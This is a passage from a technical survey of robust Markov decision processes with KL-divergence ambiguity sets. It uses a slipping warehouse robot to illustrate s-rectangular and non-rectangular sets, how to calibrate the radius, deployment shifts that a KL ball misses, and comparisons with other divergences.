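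Whether sharing the budget makes the plan less cautious also depends on the size of the budget. With $\kappa = \delta$, the s-rectangular set lies inside the product of balls of radius $\delta$, so robust values stay the same or rise. Li, Wang and Si instead set the budget to $\delta$ times the number of actions. Their set contains the product, so its robust values are equal or lower. With this budget and $\delta = 0.1$, the coin toss at the pillar is worth 7.43 and always going left is worth 6.68.

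A fixed total budget has the opposite problem. If the designer divided the two ways past the pillar into ten equally slippery paths, the adversary would have only 0.01 nats for each, and the robust value would rise to 8.55. If the ten paths are the same piece of floor under different names, the higher value does not reflect any added robustness.

### Computing the s-rectangular worst case

Because the best policy may randomise, the planner can no longer evaluate each action separately and take the maximum. *Robust ϕ-Divergence MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2022) exchanges the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary looks for the transition probabilities that minimise the value of the best action.

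Let $b_a(s') = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$ be the total value of taking action $a$ and reaching $s'$. The smallest KL divergence that brings the expected value of the action down to a target $\beta$ is

$$C_a(\beta) = \max_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\beta - \log\sum_{s'} P_0(s'|s,a)\,e^{-\alpha b_a(s')}\Big\}.$$

This is again a search over one number, with $\alpha$ corresponding to $1/\lambda$ in the dual for a single ball. An outer bisection then finds the lowest target that the adversary can afford:

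1. Choose a target $\beta$ and compute $C_a(\beta)$ for each action.
2. Add up these costs. An action whose nominal value is already below $\beta$ costs nothing.
3. Lower the target if the total is within $\kappa$, and raise it otherwise.

At the pillar, a target of 8 requires a slip probability of 0.2 on both sides, which gives a total KL divergence of $2 \times 0.044 = 0.089$ nats. This is within the limit. A target of 7.5 requires 0.185 nats, which exceeds it. The bisection converges to 7.93.

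The search also gives the policy. At the final target, the best $\alpha$ for an action is the number of extra nats the adversary would need to lower that action's value by one more unit. If no action has reached its lowest possible value, the robot should choose each action with probability proportional to its $\alpha$, so it favours actions whose values are harder to lower.

Suppose the right side of the pillar is more slippery, with a nominal slip probability of 0.2. The final target is then about 7.50, with $\alpha \approx 0.110$ for the left and 0.029 for the right, and the robot should go left 79 per cent of the time. Compared with always going left, this raises the worst-case value from 7.43 to 7.50 but lowers the nominal value from 9 to 8.79. This is worthwhile only if the worst case matters far more than the usual one.

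For $S$ states and $A$ actions, a full update takes time of order $S^2 A\log A$, ignoring factors that depend on accuracy. In Ho and colleagues' tests on random problems with 300 states and 300 actions, a KL update took 0.18 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for the commercial solver MOSEK. Computation time is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid s-rectangular sets.

With these sets, however, the worst case for the delivery over two ramps is still 0.671, because the ramps are different states and each still has its own budget. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) cites a result that (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow general dynamic programming without restrictions on the rewards. Methods that link different states therefore have to restrict the rewards, give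 the robot more information or do without the usual Bellman equation.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clément link the states through a small number of factors. Each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states, and every transition is a mixture of the factors:

$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, non-negative and add up to 1. When the adversary changes a factor, it affects every transition that uses that factor. Each factor has its own ambiguity set, a condition called r-rectangularity.

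If the reward depends only on the state and action, this model is easy to solve. For given next-state values, the adversary picks the worst distribution for each factor. Because the weights are non-negative, these choices minimize the expected value at every state-action pair simultaneously. The robust Bellman recursion therefore holds, and some optimal policy is deterministic.

But factors therefore cannot represent the conflict between the two ramps. If a factor set allows the slip probability to reach 0.164 on each ramp separately, it also allows 0.164 on both at once. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that when rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it.

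In two examples, Goyal and Grand-Clément found that the factor model gave policies with better worst-case and nominal rewards than an s-rectangular set did, and they concluded that the factor model was less conservative. But linking transitions does not by itself change the worst case, so any such advantage must come from tighter limits on individual transitions.

The factors can tighten those limits. Suppose each fast step is an equal mixture of a dry-floor factor with slip probability 0.02 and a polished-floor factor with slip probability 0.18, so the nominal slip probability is again 0.1. KL balls of radius 0.1 around the two factors let their slip probabilities rise to 0.109 and 0.369, so the mixture's slip probability can reach 0.239. A KL ball of the same radius around the mixture would allow 0.257. Balls around the factors are never looser than a ball of equal radius around the mixture,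 because the KL divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their corresponding components.

The model also needs a transition matrix that a few factors can describe. Each factor specifies actual next states, not relative movements such as "one metre forward". If steps from a thousand positions lead to a thousand different positions, the model needs about a thousand factors rather than a few common causes.

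If the reward depends on the next state, the worst cases can conflict even with one factor. Grand-Clément shows that computing a policy's worst-case return is then NP-hard in general, and that the best policy may need memory. In his example, an unknown but fixed coin determines every next state, and each action is a bet on the next toss. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best stationary policy guarantees a return of $-3.33$, while observing one toss and then betting on that side guarantees $-2.66$.

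### Counting and remembering deviations

Another approach, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets the adversary depart from the nominal kernel at most $k$ times along a trajectory. Grand-Clément describes how to solve this model by adding a counter to the state. At each step, the adversary either follows the nominal kernel and leaves the counter unchanged, or uses the worst distribution and increases the counter by one. The recursion then runs on $k+1$ copies of the state space.

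With a ball of radius 0.03 and one permitted deviation, the adversary can make only one of the two ramps slippery. The worst case is $0.819 \times 0.9 = 0.737$, between the product set's 0.671 and the true 0.806. This model fits isolated disturbances, such as a single spill, but not a worn floor, which affects every step.

A generalisation called k-rectangularity tracks which possibilities remain after the adversary's earlier choices, not just a count. It applies to tasks with a fixed end in which the robot visits each state at most once. The number $k$ is the largest number of different sets of remaining possibilities that those choices can produce. Suppose the load can only be forward, centred or back. The adversary's choice of slip probability on the upward ramp then determines the load position, and with it the slip probability on the downward ramp. The downward ramp therefore has at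 most four sets to track, one for each load position and one for the situation before any choice. Adding the current set to the state gives the correct worst case of 0.806.

But the policy can use this information only if the robot has it. Grand-Clément points out that observing the next state does not normally reveal the probabilities behind it. A single slip looks the same whether its probability was 0.1 or 0.164. If the robot has a sensor that measures the load position, the assumption is reasonable, and the designer could have put the load position into the state from the start. A cause that varies continuously would also need a finite grid of values, and several causes would need a grid of all their combinations.

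### Searching for the worst kernel directly

Non-rectangular sets also have a statistical justification. According to Li, Kuhn and Sutter, for large samples the smallest confidence regions around a maximum-likelihood estimate are ellipsoids that link all the transitions. They model the kernel as an affine function of parameters $\xi$ and search such sets for the worst case using the gradient of the policy's value with respect to $\xi$, without a Bellman recursion.

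The ramp example shows why following the gradient is not enough. Its only parameter is $x$, and the probability of success is $0.81 - x^2$. The gradient is zero at the nominal kernel, where $x = 0$, so a search that starts there stays there and returns 0.81, the highest success probability in the set instead of the lowest.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter give two ways to evaluate a policy. The first, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each gradient step and moves the result back into the set if it falls outside. The noise lets the search escape points such as $x = 0$, and the method finds the global worst case, but they describe it as inefficient. The second is deterministic and efficient but approximate. Its error bound grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular, so the bound is weakest for the sets that a product approximates worst.

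The method improves the policy by alternating between finding a bad kernel and adjusting the policy against it. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best stationary policy in $O(1/\varepsilon^4)$ iterations. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller can therefore take 10,000 times as many iterations, while robust value iteration on a product set needs only about 22 more passes at $\gamma = 0.9$. Unless P = NP, the general hardness result rules out a method that comes close to value iteration's speed on every linked set. The method's guarantee also covers only stationary policies, and a policy with memory may do better on a linked set.

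Kumar and colleagues study the narrower problem of a fixed policy and a single $L_p$ limit on the whole kernel. They write the set of kernels within this limit as a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the limit among the state-action pairs. The same decomposition works for a shared KL budget, because every kernel in the shared set belongs to the product of balls whose radii are that kernel's divergences at each pair. The worst-case return is therefore the lowest robust value over all divisions of the budget. In the two-aisle example, the division was 0.05 nats for each aisle, but a large problem requires choosing a radius for every state-action pair.

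For $L_p$ sets, Kumar and colleagues simplify this search by showing that the worst kernel changes every transition distribution in the same direction, but by different amounts. The penalty for robustness then depends only on that direction, those amounts, and quantities computed under the nominal kernel. Their algorithms based on the resulting formula clearly outperformed brute-force search.

The formula requires a radius small enough that no kernel in the set has negative probabilities. Because the set allows changes in every direction, such a radius exists only if every action in training has a positive probability of leading to every state. The slow gait violates this condition because it never slips, and so does any warehouse where the robot cannot cross the floor in one step.

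Work on non-rectangular sets has also moved beyond discounted rewards, as in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), which considers long-run average reward.

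## What training-deployment mismatch the ball represents

A robust value guarantees something about deployment only if the ambiguity set contains the deployment kernel. Whether it does depends on which changes to the kernel have a small KL divergence and on how the designer chose the radius. Neither the dual nor the Bellman equation can show whether the set contains the deployment kernel.

### Reasons for measuring mismatch with KL divergence

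The main statistical argument for KL divergence is that it limits how quickly data can reveal a change. Suppose an inspector watches $n$ fast steps, each starting from upright. The floor is either the training floor $P_0$ or the worst floor $P$ in the ball of radius 0.1, where the robot slips with probability 0.257. The inspector can make two errors, raising a false alarm on $P_0$ or missing the change on $P$.

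Stein's lemma, which *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (2016) includes in its preliminaries, gives the best possible trade-off between misses and false alarms for long records. If the inspector keeps the probability of a miss below a fixed level, the lowest achievable false-alarm probability shrinks roughly like $e^{-nD(P\|P_0)}$. The rate $D(P\|P_0)$ is at most $\delta$ per step for every kernel in the ball. If the inspector instead fixes the false-alarm probability, the lowest achievable miss probability shrinks at the rate $D(P_0\|P)$, the divergence that defines the likelihood ball. For these two floors, the rates are 0.100 and 0.078 respectively.

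Another bound holds for records of any length. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the two distributions of the whole record, which is $nD(P\|P_0)$ for independent steps. The two error probabilities of any test add up to at least the overlap $\sum \min(P,P_0)$ over all possible records. The overlap is at least $\tfrac12\big(\sum\sqrt{P P_0}\big)^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and this square is at least $e^{-D}$ by Jensen's inequality. The average of the two error probabilities is therefore at least $\tfrac14 e^{-D}$.

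A small divergence makes a change hard to detect, but a change with a large divergence can also be hard to detect. For example, a drain that traps the robot on one step in a million has infinite divergence from a simulator without a drain, yet a record of 100 steps will almost certainly not reveal it. Difficulty of detection is therefore a reason to include every kernel in the ball, but not a reason to exclude the kernels outside it.

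KL divergence also doesn't depend on how the designer labels or arranges the states, so the designer doesn't have to define a distance between them. Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, uses the same kind of ball to design tests that still work when the real distributions differ somewhat from the assumed ones. He cites an argument from differential geometry that relative entropy is a natural distance between statistical models.

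But the divergence depends on how finely the states describe the world. Suppose the simulator records whether an upright robot lands left or right of the aisle's centre line, with probability 0.45 each. The real floor tilts slightly, which changes these probabilities to 0.70 and 0.20 and leaves the slip probability at 0.1. The divergence is 0.147, so the real kernel is outside the ball of radius 0.1, even though the side doesn't affect the reward. If the simulator hadn't recorded the side, the divergence would be zero.

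The robust value is still a valid lower bound in this case. An expected value depends only on the total probability of each value, and merging next states never increases the KL divergence. The bound therefore holds whenever the divergence is within the radius after merging all next states with the same robust value. A designer who finds that a plausible kernel lies outside the ball should check this before increasing the radius.

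Any next state that has zero probability in the simulator also has zero probability under every model in the ball, as shown earlier. This is useful when the transition is physically impossible, such as a robot walking through a wall, but harmful when the next state is missing only because nobody modelled it.

The simple dual is a good reason to use KL balls in large problems, but it does not affect which shifts will occur.

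### How divergence adds up over a trajectory

The radius limits the change at one step, while a deployed policy takes many. Write $\tau = (s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_T)$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps and $\mu$ for the distribution of the starting state. Under policy $\pi$ and kernel $P$, the trajectory has probability

$$\mathbb{P}_P(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Changing the kernel from $P_0$ to $P$ leaves $\mu$ and $\pi$ unchanged, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities:

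$$\log\frac{\mathbb{P}_P(\tau)}{\mathbb{P}_{P_0}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

Now average over trajectories drawn from $P$. Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the average of each term is the KL divergence at that state-action pair. This gives the chain rule:

$$D(\mathbb{P}_P\|\mathbb{P}_{P_0}) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \le T\delta.$$

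The same derivation works if the adversary changes the kernel over time. At radius 0.1, the divergence over 20 steps can reach 2 nats.

The robot reaches 2 nats only if somebody sets it upright after each fall. If it stays down after the first fall, it takes 3.9 fast steps on average, and the fallen state contributes nothing, so the total is about 0.39 nats. A longer run hardly adds to this. The total also depends on the policy, because only the state-action pairs that the robot visits count, so a robot that always walks slowly never collects evidence about the fast gait.

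With (s,a)-rectangular balls, the adversary gets a new divergence budget at every step. A designer could instead limit the divergence of the whole trajectory. To compare the two, suppose somebody sets the robot upright after each fall, and the score is the number of steps out of 20 on which it stays upright. The training average is 18.

| Limit on the adversary | Worst average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats at every step | 14.9 |
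| 0.1 nats for the whole trajectory | 17.4 |
| 2 nats for the whole trajectory | 14.9 |

With 0.1 nats for the whole trajectory, the adversary can use only 0.005 nats at each step, which raises the slip probability to 0.131. The loss is about a fifth of what it would be if the budget were renewed at every step.

The first and last rows agree only because all 20 steps matter equally. If only one step mattered, such as one crossing a ledge, an adversary with 2 nats for the whole trajectory could use them all on that step and raise the slip probability to 0.95, whereas a limit of 0.1 nats per step would cap it at 0.257. By the chain rule, the trajectory ball of radius $T\delta$ contains everything the product of per-step balls allows, so its worst case is at least as bad.

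A budget for the whole trajectory, like a limit on the number of deviations, suits a temporary disturbance such as a spill, while a budget renewed at each step suits a lasting change. For a deterministic policy and a fixed starting state, the worst case over the trajectory ball is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) of the total return. Because the entropic risk measure has the tower property, the planner can compute the entropic risk step by step for each $\lambda$ and then search for the best $\lambda$.

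### Calibrating the radius by detection error

Economists who study robust decisions have a method for choosing how much misspecification to guard against. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) proposes guarding against models that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the nominal one. It measures how hard the models are to tell apart with the detection error probability, which *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* (Okubo) describes as the average of the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss.

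Anderson and his co-authors calibrate a penalty on divergence, but the same method can set a radius:

1. Choose the number of observations $n$ and a target error probability, such as 10 per cent.
2. Pick a trial radius and find the worst kernel in the ball.
3. Compute how often a likelihood-ratio test on $n$ observations would confuse that kernel with the nominal one.
4. Raise the radius if the error probability is above the target, and lower it otherwise.

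The likelihood-ratio test picks whichever kernel gives the observed data the higher probability. No other test has a lower average error. The next table applies it to the training floor and the worst floor in the ball of radius 0.1.

| Fast steps observed | Total divergence (nats) | Exact error probability | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.066 | 0.057 |
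| 100 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

The last column is $\Phi(-\sqrt{D/2})$, where $D$ is the total divergence and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula is exact if the observations are normal and only their mean shifts. A designer can use it to choose a starting radius quickly. An error probability of 10 per cent corresponds to a total divergence of about 3.3 nats, or a radius of $3.3/n$. For 100 fast steps, the radius is 0.033, the worst slip probability is 0.185, and the exact error probability is about 11 per cent.

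In complicated models, the exact error probability is hard to compute, so Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound due to Herman Chernoff. In an example with 200 periods and a total divergence of 1 nat, the bound is 0.389, while the actual error probability is 0.240. Calibrating with the bound therefore makes the set too large. For normal distributions, setting the bound to 10 per cent allows a total of 6.4 nats, almost twice the 3.3 nats from the exact calculation.

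The Chernoff bound also applies when the alternative model allows outcomes that the nominal model rules out. After 100 steps, the best test for the one-in-a-million drain has an average error of 0.49995, almost the same as guessing. A set of all hard-to-detect kernels would contain this drain, but a KL ball does not. Calibrating the ball's radius by detection error therefore selects only some of these kernels.

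Anderson and his co-authors acknowledge that their detection problem is too simple in some ways. It compares two equally likely models after a fixed amount of data and treats a missed change and a false alarm as equally bad, though a missed change on a slippery floor could do far more harm. A real inspector also doesn't know in advance which alternative to test for, so detection is harder in practice than in their calculation.

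Their decision maker has a reason not to wait for more data, because the alternatives take so long to tell apart, given how heavily the future is discounted, that the doubt is practically permanent. This argument is less convincing for a robot that takes thousands of steps a day. At radius 0.1, a hundred fast steps on the real floor would usually be enough to tell whether it matches the training floor or the worst one in the ball. A robust policy can protect the robot during those steps, but afterwards the engineers should update the nominal kernel.

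The method also requires observations from the environment where the policy will act. In the economists' models, past and future data come from the same economy. A designer with only simulator data could still set $n$ to the number of steps the robot will take before someone checks its record. The radius would then cover changes that this check is likely to miss.

### Setting the radius for estimation error

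When the data do come from the deployment environment, they can determine the radius. Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest choosing the size of the likelihood region by resampling the data or by a large-sample approximation, to give it the desired confidence level. For the approximation, let $f$ be the observed frequencies in $n$ trials and $P$ the true distribution. Then $2nD(f\|P)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of possible next states.

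With two next states, the 95 per cent point of this distribution is 3.84, so after 100 observations the 95 per cent likelihood region has a radius of $3.84/200 \approx 0.019$. If the robot slipped on 10 of 100 fast steps, the region contains slip probabilities from about 0.051 to 0.169. At 0.169, always walking fast is worth 3.97, just below the 4 that slow walking earns if the slow gait is known to be safe. With 20 slips in 200 steps, the upper limit falls to 0.147 and the robust value of fast walking rises to 4.31, so the robot should walk fast.

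By the small-radius formula, a ball of radius $\delta$ lowers the expected value by about $\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$. When $\delta = 3.84/(2n)$, the reduction is $1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)/n}$, so the worst case is approximately the lower end of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected next-state value.

For the same confidence, the radius must be larger when there are more possible next states or more state-action pairs to cover. With ten possible next states instead of two, the 95 per cent point rises from 3.84 to 16.9, and the radius after 100 observations rises from 0.019 to 0.085. If the designer wants 95 per cent confidence that every ball contains its true distribution, the permitted 5 per cent failure probability can be divided equally among the pairs. For a thousand pairs with two next states and 100 observations each, this gives a radius of about 0.082.

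The approximation is unreliable for next states that appear rarely or never in the data. If the robot takes 100 slow steps without slipping, the formula allows slip probabilities up to 1.9 per cent, but the exact one-sided 95 per cent limit is 3.0 per cent.

The order of the arguments of the KL divergence matters more here than the radius. If the true slip probability is 0.01, the engineer will see no slips in 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time. A KL ball centred on those data contains only a floor with slip probability zero, so no radius gives it 95 per cent coverage. The likelihood ball can still include the true floor.

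*Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets* (Ramani, 2023) proves two kinds of guarantee for balls around observed frequencies. If the radii shrink to zero as the data grow, the robust value converges to the best value in the true MDP. With finitely many observations, the robust value is, with high probability, a lower bound on the chosen policy's value in the true MDP. The distances covered include KL in the likelihood order, which the paper calls "Burg".

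These guarantees can require a conservative radius, so Ramani also tunes it by experiment. For a range of radii, he records the policy's value in the true model and how often that value is at least as high as the robust value. The designer can then choose a smaller radius and accept that the bound will fail more often. All of this assumes that the observations come from the true MDP.

### Setting the radius for a structural shift

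Applying the confidence formula to a million simulated fast steps gives a radius of about 0.0000019. The divergence of a floor with twice the slip probability is 0.044, more than 20,000 times as large. Using the smaller radius for deployment would leave the robot with almost no protection.

Wang and Zhang name limited data and structural shifts as separate reasons for a mismatch, but a single radius often has to cover both. Hansen and Sargent draw finer distinctions in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, using "risk" for unknown outcomes with known probabilities, "ambiguity" for not knowing how much weight to give to alternative models, and "misspecification" for unknown ways in which a model's probabilities are wrong. In these terms, a slip on a known floor is a risk, doubt about which of several modelled floors is present is ambiguity, and an unknown difference between the warehouse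 and the simulator is misspecification. The "ambiguity set" of robust reinforcement learning can cover either ambiguity or misspecification.

The designer can't simply add a radius for estimation error to a radius for structural shift, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the slip probability is 0.1 in the simulator and 0.2 in the warehouse, and an engineer estimates the simulator's probability as 0.05 from a small sample. The divergence of the warehouse from the simulator is 0.044, and that of the simulator from the estimate is 0.021. The sum is 0.065, but the divergence of the warehouse from the estimate is 0.140. It is safer to compute the divergence of each plausible deployment kernel from the estimate at the ball's centre.

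An expert can help set the radius by bounding a physical quantity. If friction tests show that the fast gait's slip probability never exceeds 0.2, the designer can calculate the corresponding radius of 0.044 around the training floor's transition distribution. Each state-action pair needs its own calculation.

Algorithms can also limit the radius, but these limits are not evidence about deployment. Wang and Zhang interpret the radius as a measure of confidence in the nominal model and assume that it is small. Their convergence proof requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\delta}) < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the radius must be below 0.0062, which keeps the slip probability below about 0.135. They report that the method can work at much larger radii, but a designer who expects a slip probability of 0.2 would have to rely on experiments because the proof does not cover that case.

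With observations from the deployment environment, the designer can move the centre of the ball as well as change its radius. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that sets centred on the training kernel must be very large when the shift is large, which makes the policy too cautious. It instead estimates the deployment kernel from a few samples and centres the set on that estimate. If the estimate is closer to the deployment kernel than the training kernel is, a smaller radius is enough.

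Their estimate is the distribution that gives the deployment samples the highest likelihood, subject to constraints that relate it to the training kernel. They consider several kinds of side information:

- a limit on the distance from the training distribution, which can come from known ranges of friction, actuator gain or payload mass;
- a limit on how much an average may change, such as the robot's average speed;
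- a cap $B$ on how many times more likely any next state can become;
- knowledge that some parameters are the same in both environments, for example because the robot's geometry is unchanged and only its load differs.

Suppose engineers record 20 fast steps in the warehouse and see one slip. The estimated slip probability is 0.05, but the 95 per cent likelihood region has a radius of 0.096 and includes values up to 0.20. The robust value of fast walking is then 3.55. If friction tests rule out slip probabilities above 0.12, applying that limit directly to the set raises the robust value to 4.81. This changes the robust choice from slow walking to fast walking.

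Knowing which parameters are the same in training and deployment can help even more. Suppose an upright robot either stays upright or slips and lands in one of ten positions, which gives eleven possible next states. If all eleven probabilities may have changed, the 95 per cent radius after 20 steps is 0.46, and the slip probability can reach 0.48. If the relative frequencies of the ten landing positions are known to be the same as in training, only the slip probability is unknown, so the radius is again 0.096 and the highest slip probability is 0.20.

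A cap on probability ratios translates less well into a KL radius. As in the comparison with CVaR, a cap of $B$ only bounds the divergence by $\log B$. For $B = 2$, this gives a radius of 0.69, although doubling the fast gait's slip probability produces a divergence of only 0.044 nats. Imposing the cap directly on the set is better. The cap also rules out next states that have zero training probability, so Awad and colleagues smooth the training distribution if the two environments may have different supports.

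Their robust sets use total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), so their error bounds do not carry over to KL balls. Centring a KL ball on a small deployment sample can be dangerous. If the real slip probability is 0.12, 20 fast steps will include no slips about 8 per cent of the time. A ball around those data would contain only a floor with no slips, so it would give less protection than a ball around the training floor. For state-action pairs without deployment samples, they use the training distribution or a uniform one. The radius at those pairs still has to come from expert judgement.

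### Shifts that the ball misses

Some deployment shifts fall outside a KL ball at any radius, or have a structure that a product of balls can't express.

| Shift | Why a product of KL balls misses it | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A next state that training rules out | The divergence is infinite | A likelihood ball or a smoothed nominal kernel |
| Transitions that change together | Each pair changes separately, so the set includes impossible combinations | A set that links the transitions |
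| Different rewards | The set contains only transition kernels | A separate set of rewards |
| Different observations | The policy responds to the wrong state | A model in which the agent doesn't see the true state |
| Hidden variables | The next state depends on the history as well as the current state | A history-dependent adversary, within limits |

A change in rewards can reverse the choice of policy even when the kernel is exactly right. Suppose the fast gait damages parcels in the real warehouse, which lowers its reward from 1 to 0.7 per step. Its value at the nominal slip probability then falls from 5.26 to 3.68, so slow walking is better.

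If no reward can differ from its training value by more than $e$, the return can differ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and the designer can subtract this from the robust value. The designer can instead record the last reward as part of the state. The adversary could then make low rewards more frequent, but only if they sometimes occurred in training, so it could not change a reward that was always 1.

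A faulty sensor can leave both the kernel and the rewards unchanged. Suppose the robot walks slowly on wet floors and fast on dry ones, and its sensor starts to report every floor as dry, so the robot walks fast on wet floors too. In the model, this is equivalent to giving the slow gait on a wet floor the transition and reward of the fast gait. If the slow gait never slipped in training, the new transition lies outside the slow gait's KL ball at any radius. Covering this failure requires an adversary that can change what the robot observes.

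Hidden variables are easier to accommodate. Suppose the floor is wet on a quarter of days, when the fast gait slips with probability 0.25, and dry on the rest, when it slips with probability 0.05. The overall slip probability is 0.1, as in the simulator. The robot can't tell which kind of day it is, and somebody sets it upright after each fall. If it slips on its first step, the day is more likely to be wet, and the probability of slipping again is 0.175. If it slips on its first two steps, that probability rises to 0.229. The probability of the next state depends on the history, so no single kernel on the states "upright" and "fallen" describes the real floor.

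Wang and colleagues compare adversaries with and without memory. They recommend a history-dependent adversary when the real system has hidden variables. For conditions that drift, such as daily demand in a shop, they suggest an adversary that can change the kernel over time, and for a fixed shift, one that keeps a single kernel. With (s,a)-rectangular balls, all three adversaries give the same robust value. The policy from the robust Bellman equation therefore keeps its guarantee on the changing floor, as long as the slip probability given any history stays in the ball. Here that probability never exceeds 0.25, which is within the ball of radius 0.1.

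A correct average does not ensure this. If the floor were wet one day in eight and the slip probability on those days were 0.4, the overall probability could still be 0.1. After several slips, however, the probability of another would approach 0.4, and the ball would need a radius of 0.31 to cover that.

A policy that remembers past slips could earn more on such a floor, but its worst-case guarantee would not improve. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) separates uncertainty about transitions from uncertainty about the distribution of hidden states, and uses detection errors to decide how much divergence to allow in that distribution. This keeps more of the structure, but the agent has to maintain beliefs about the hidden states.

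Other decision makers can also make an environment depend on history. Wang and his co-authors give the example of a bidding program that trains in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and is then deployed in first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid. Its competitors may adapt to its past bids, and a history-dependent adversary can represent this if the probabilities of winning and losing stay within the ball. But the new payment rule also changes the value of winning. A set of transition kernels covers that change only if the state includes the price paid and the new prices already had positive probability in training.

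## How KL balls compare with other ambiguity sets

Unlike a KL ball, some ambiguity sets allow next states that have zero probability in training. The sets also differ in how much probability the adversary can move and where. Replacing the KL ball with any of them at each state-action pair changes only the inner minimisation in the robust Bellman equation.

### Radii on one scale

Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) study four kinds of set in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* and warn that equal radii do not necessarily describe comparable changes. A fairer comparison matches the sets by the worst-case slip probability they allow. For the fast gait, this probability is 0.257 in a KL ball of radius 0.1, and the next table gives the radius at which each other set first allows it. The table also applies the same radii to the slow gait, which never slips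 in training. The Wasserstein row assumes a distance of 1 between "upright" and "fallen".

| Set | Radius | Highest slip probability, slow gait | Robust value, slow | Robust value, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.02 |
| Chi-square | 0.273 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.02 |
| Total variation | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1.66 | 3.02 |
| Wasserstein | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1.66 | 3.02 |
| Contamination | 0.174 | 0.174 | 1.56 | 3.02 |

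The fast gait has the same worst-case value under all five sets, but the robot should walk slowly under the first two and fast under the other three. This happens because matching the radii at one state-action pair does not match them at the others.

### Total variation

In symbols, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P_0) = \frac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s')-P_0(s')\big|.$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $P_0$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, the adversary moves probability $\rho$ from the next states with the highest values to the state with the lowest value. In the earlier three-outcome example, where the robot can also stumble, this adversary moves probability from "upright" only to "fallen", while the KL adversary also makes stumbling more likely.

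To find the worst case, the planner sorts the next states by value and removes probability from the top. The dual in Huang and colleagues does the same with a cap $\tau$:

$$\max_{\tau}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\min(V,\tau)\big] - \rho\,\big(\tau - \min_{s} V(s)\big)\Big\}.$$

The last minimum covers every state in the model, including states the robot never reaches from its current state in training. A step in aisle A could therefore end with the robot stuck in a drain at the far end of the warehouse. This makes sense if the designer can bound the probability of an unexpected event but can't say what the event would be. Otherwise, the designer should restrict the set to next states that are physically possible.

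Letting the adversary send the robot to any state also makes long-run average reward easier to analyze. Lu and colleagues show that with a total variation or Wasserstein ball of any positive radius, the best guaranteed average reward doesn't depend on where the robot starts. For total variation, this is because the adversary can send the robot to the worst state with some probability at every step, so the advantage of a good start eventually disappears.

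Some papers omit the factor of one half from total variation, and mixing the two conventions gives a wrong answer. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) defines total variation with the half, but its dual has $\rho/2$ where the formula above has $\rho$, which fits a radius measured without the half. For the fast gait at radius 0.157, its formula gives 8.2 instead of 7.43.

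### Chi-square divergence

The Pearson chi-square divergence is

$$\chi^2(P\|P_0) = \sum_{s'}\frac{\big(P(s')-P_0(s')\big)^2}{P_0(s')}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence, like KL divergence, is infinite when $P$ gives positive probability to a next state outside the nominal support. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* wrongly lists symmetry among the advantages of $\chi^2$ divergence. For slip probabilities 0.257 and 0.1, swapping the arguments changes the divergence from 0.273 to 0.129.

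The worst case often has a closed form. For any $P$ in a ball of radius $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[V]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V] = \sum_{s'}\frac{P(s')-P_0(s')}{\sqrt{P_0(s')}}\,\sqrt{P_0(s')}\,\big(V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V]\big) \ge -\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}.$$

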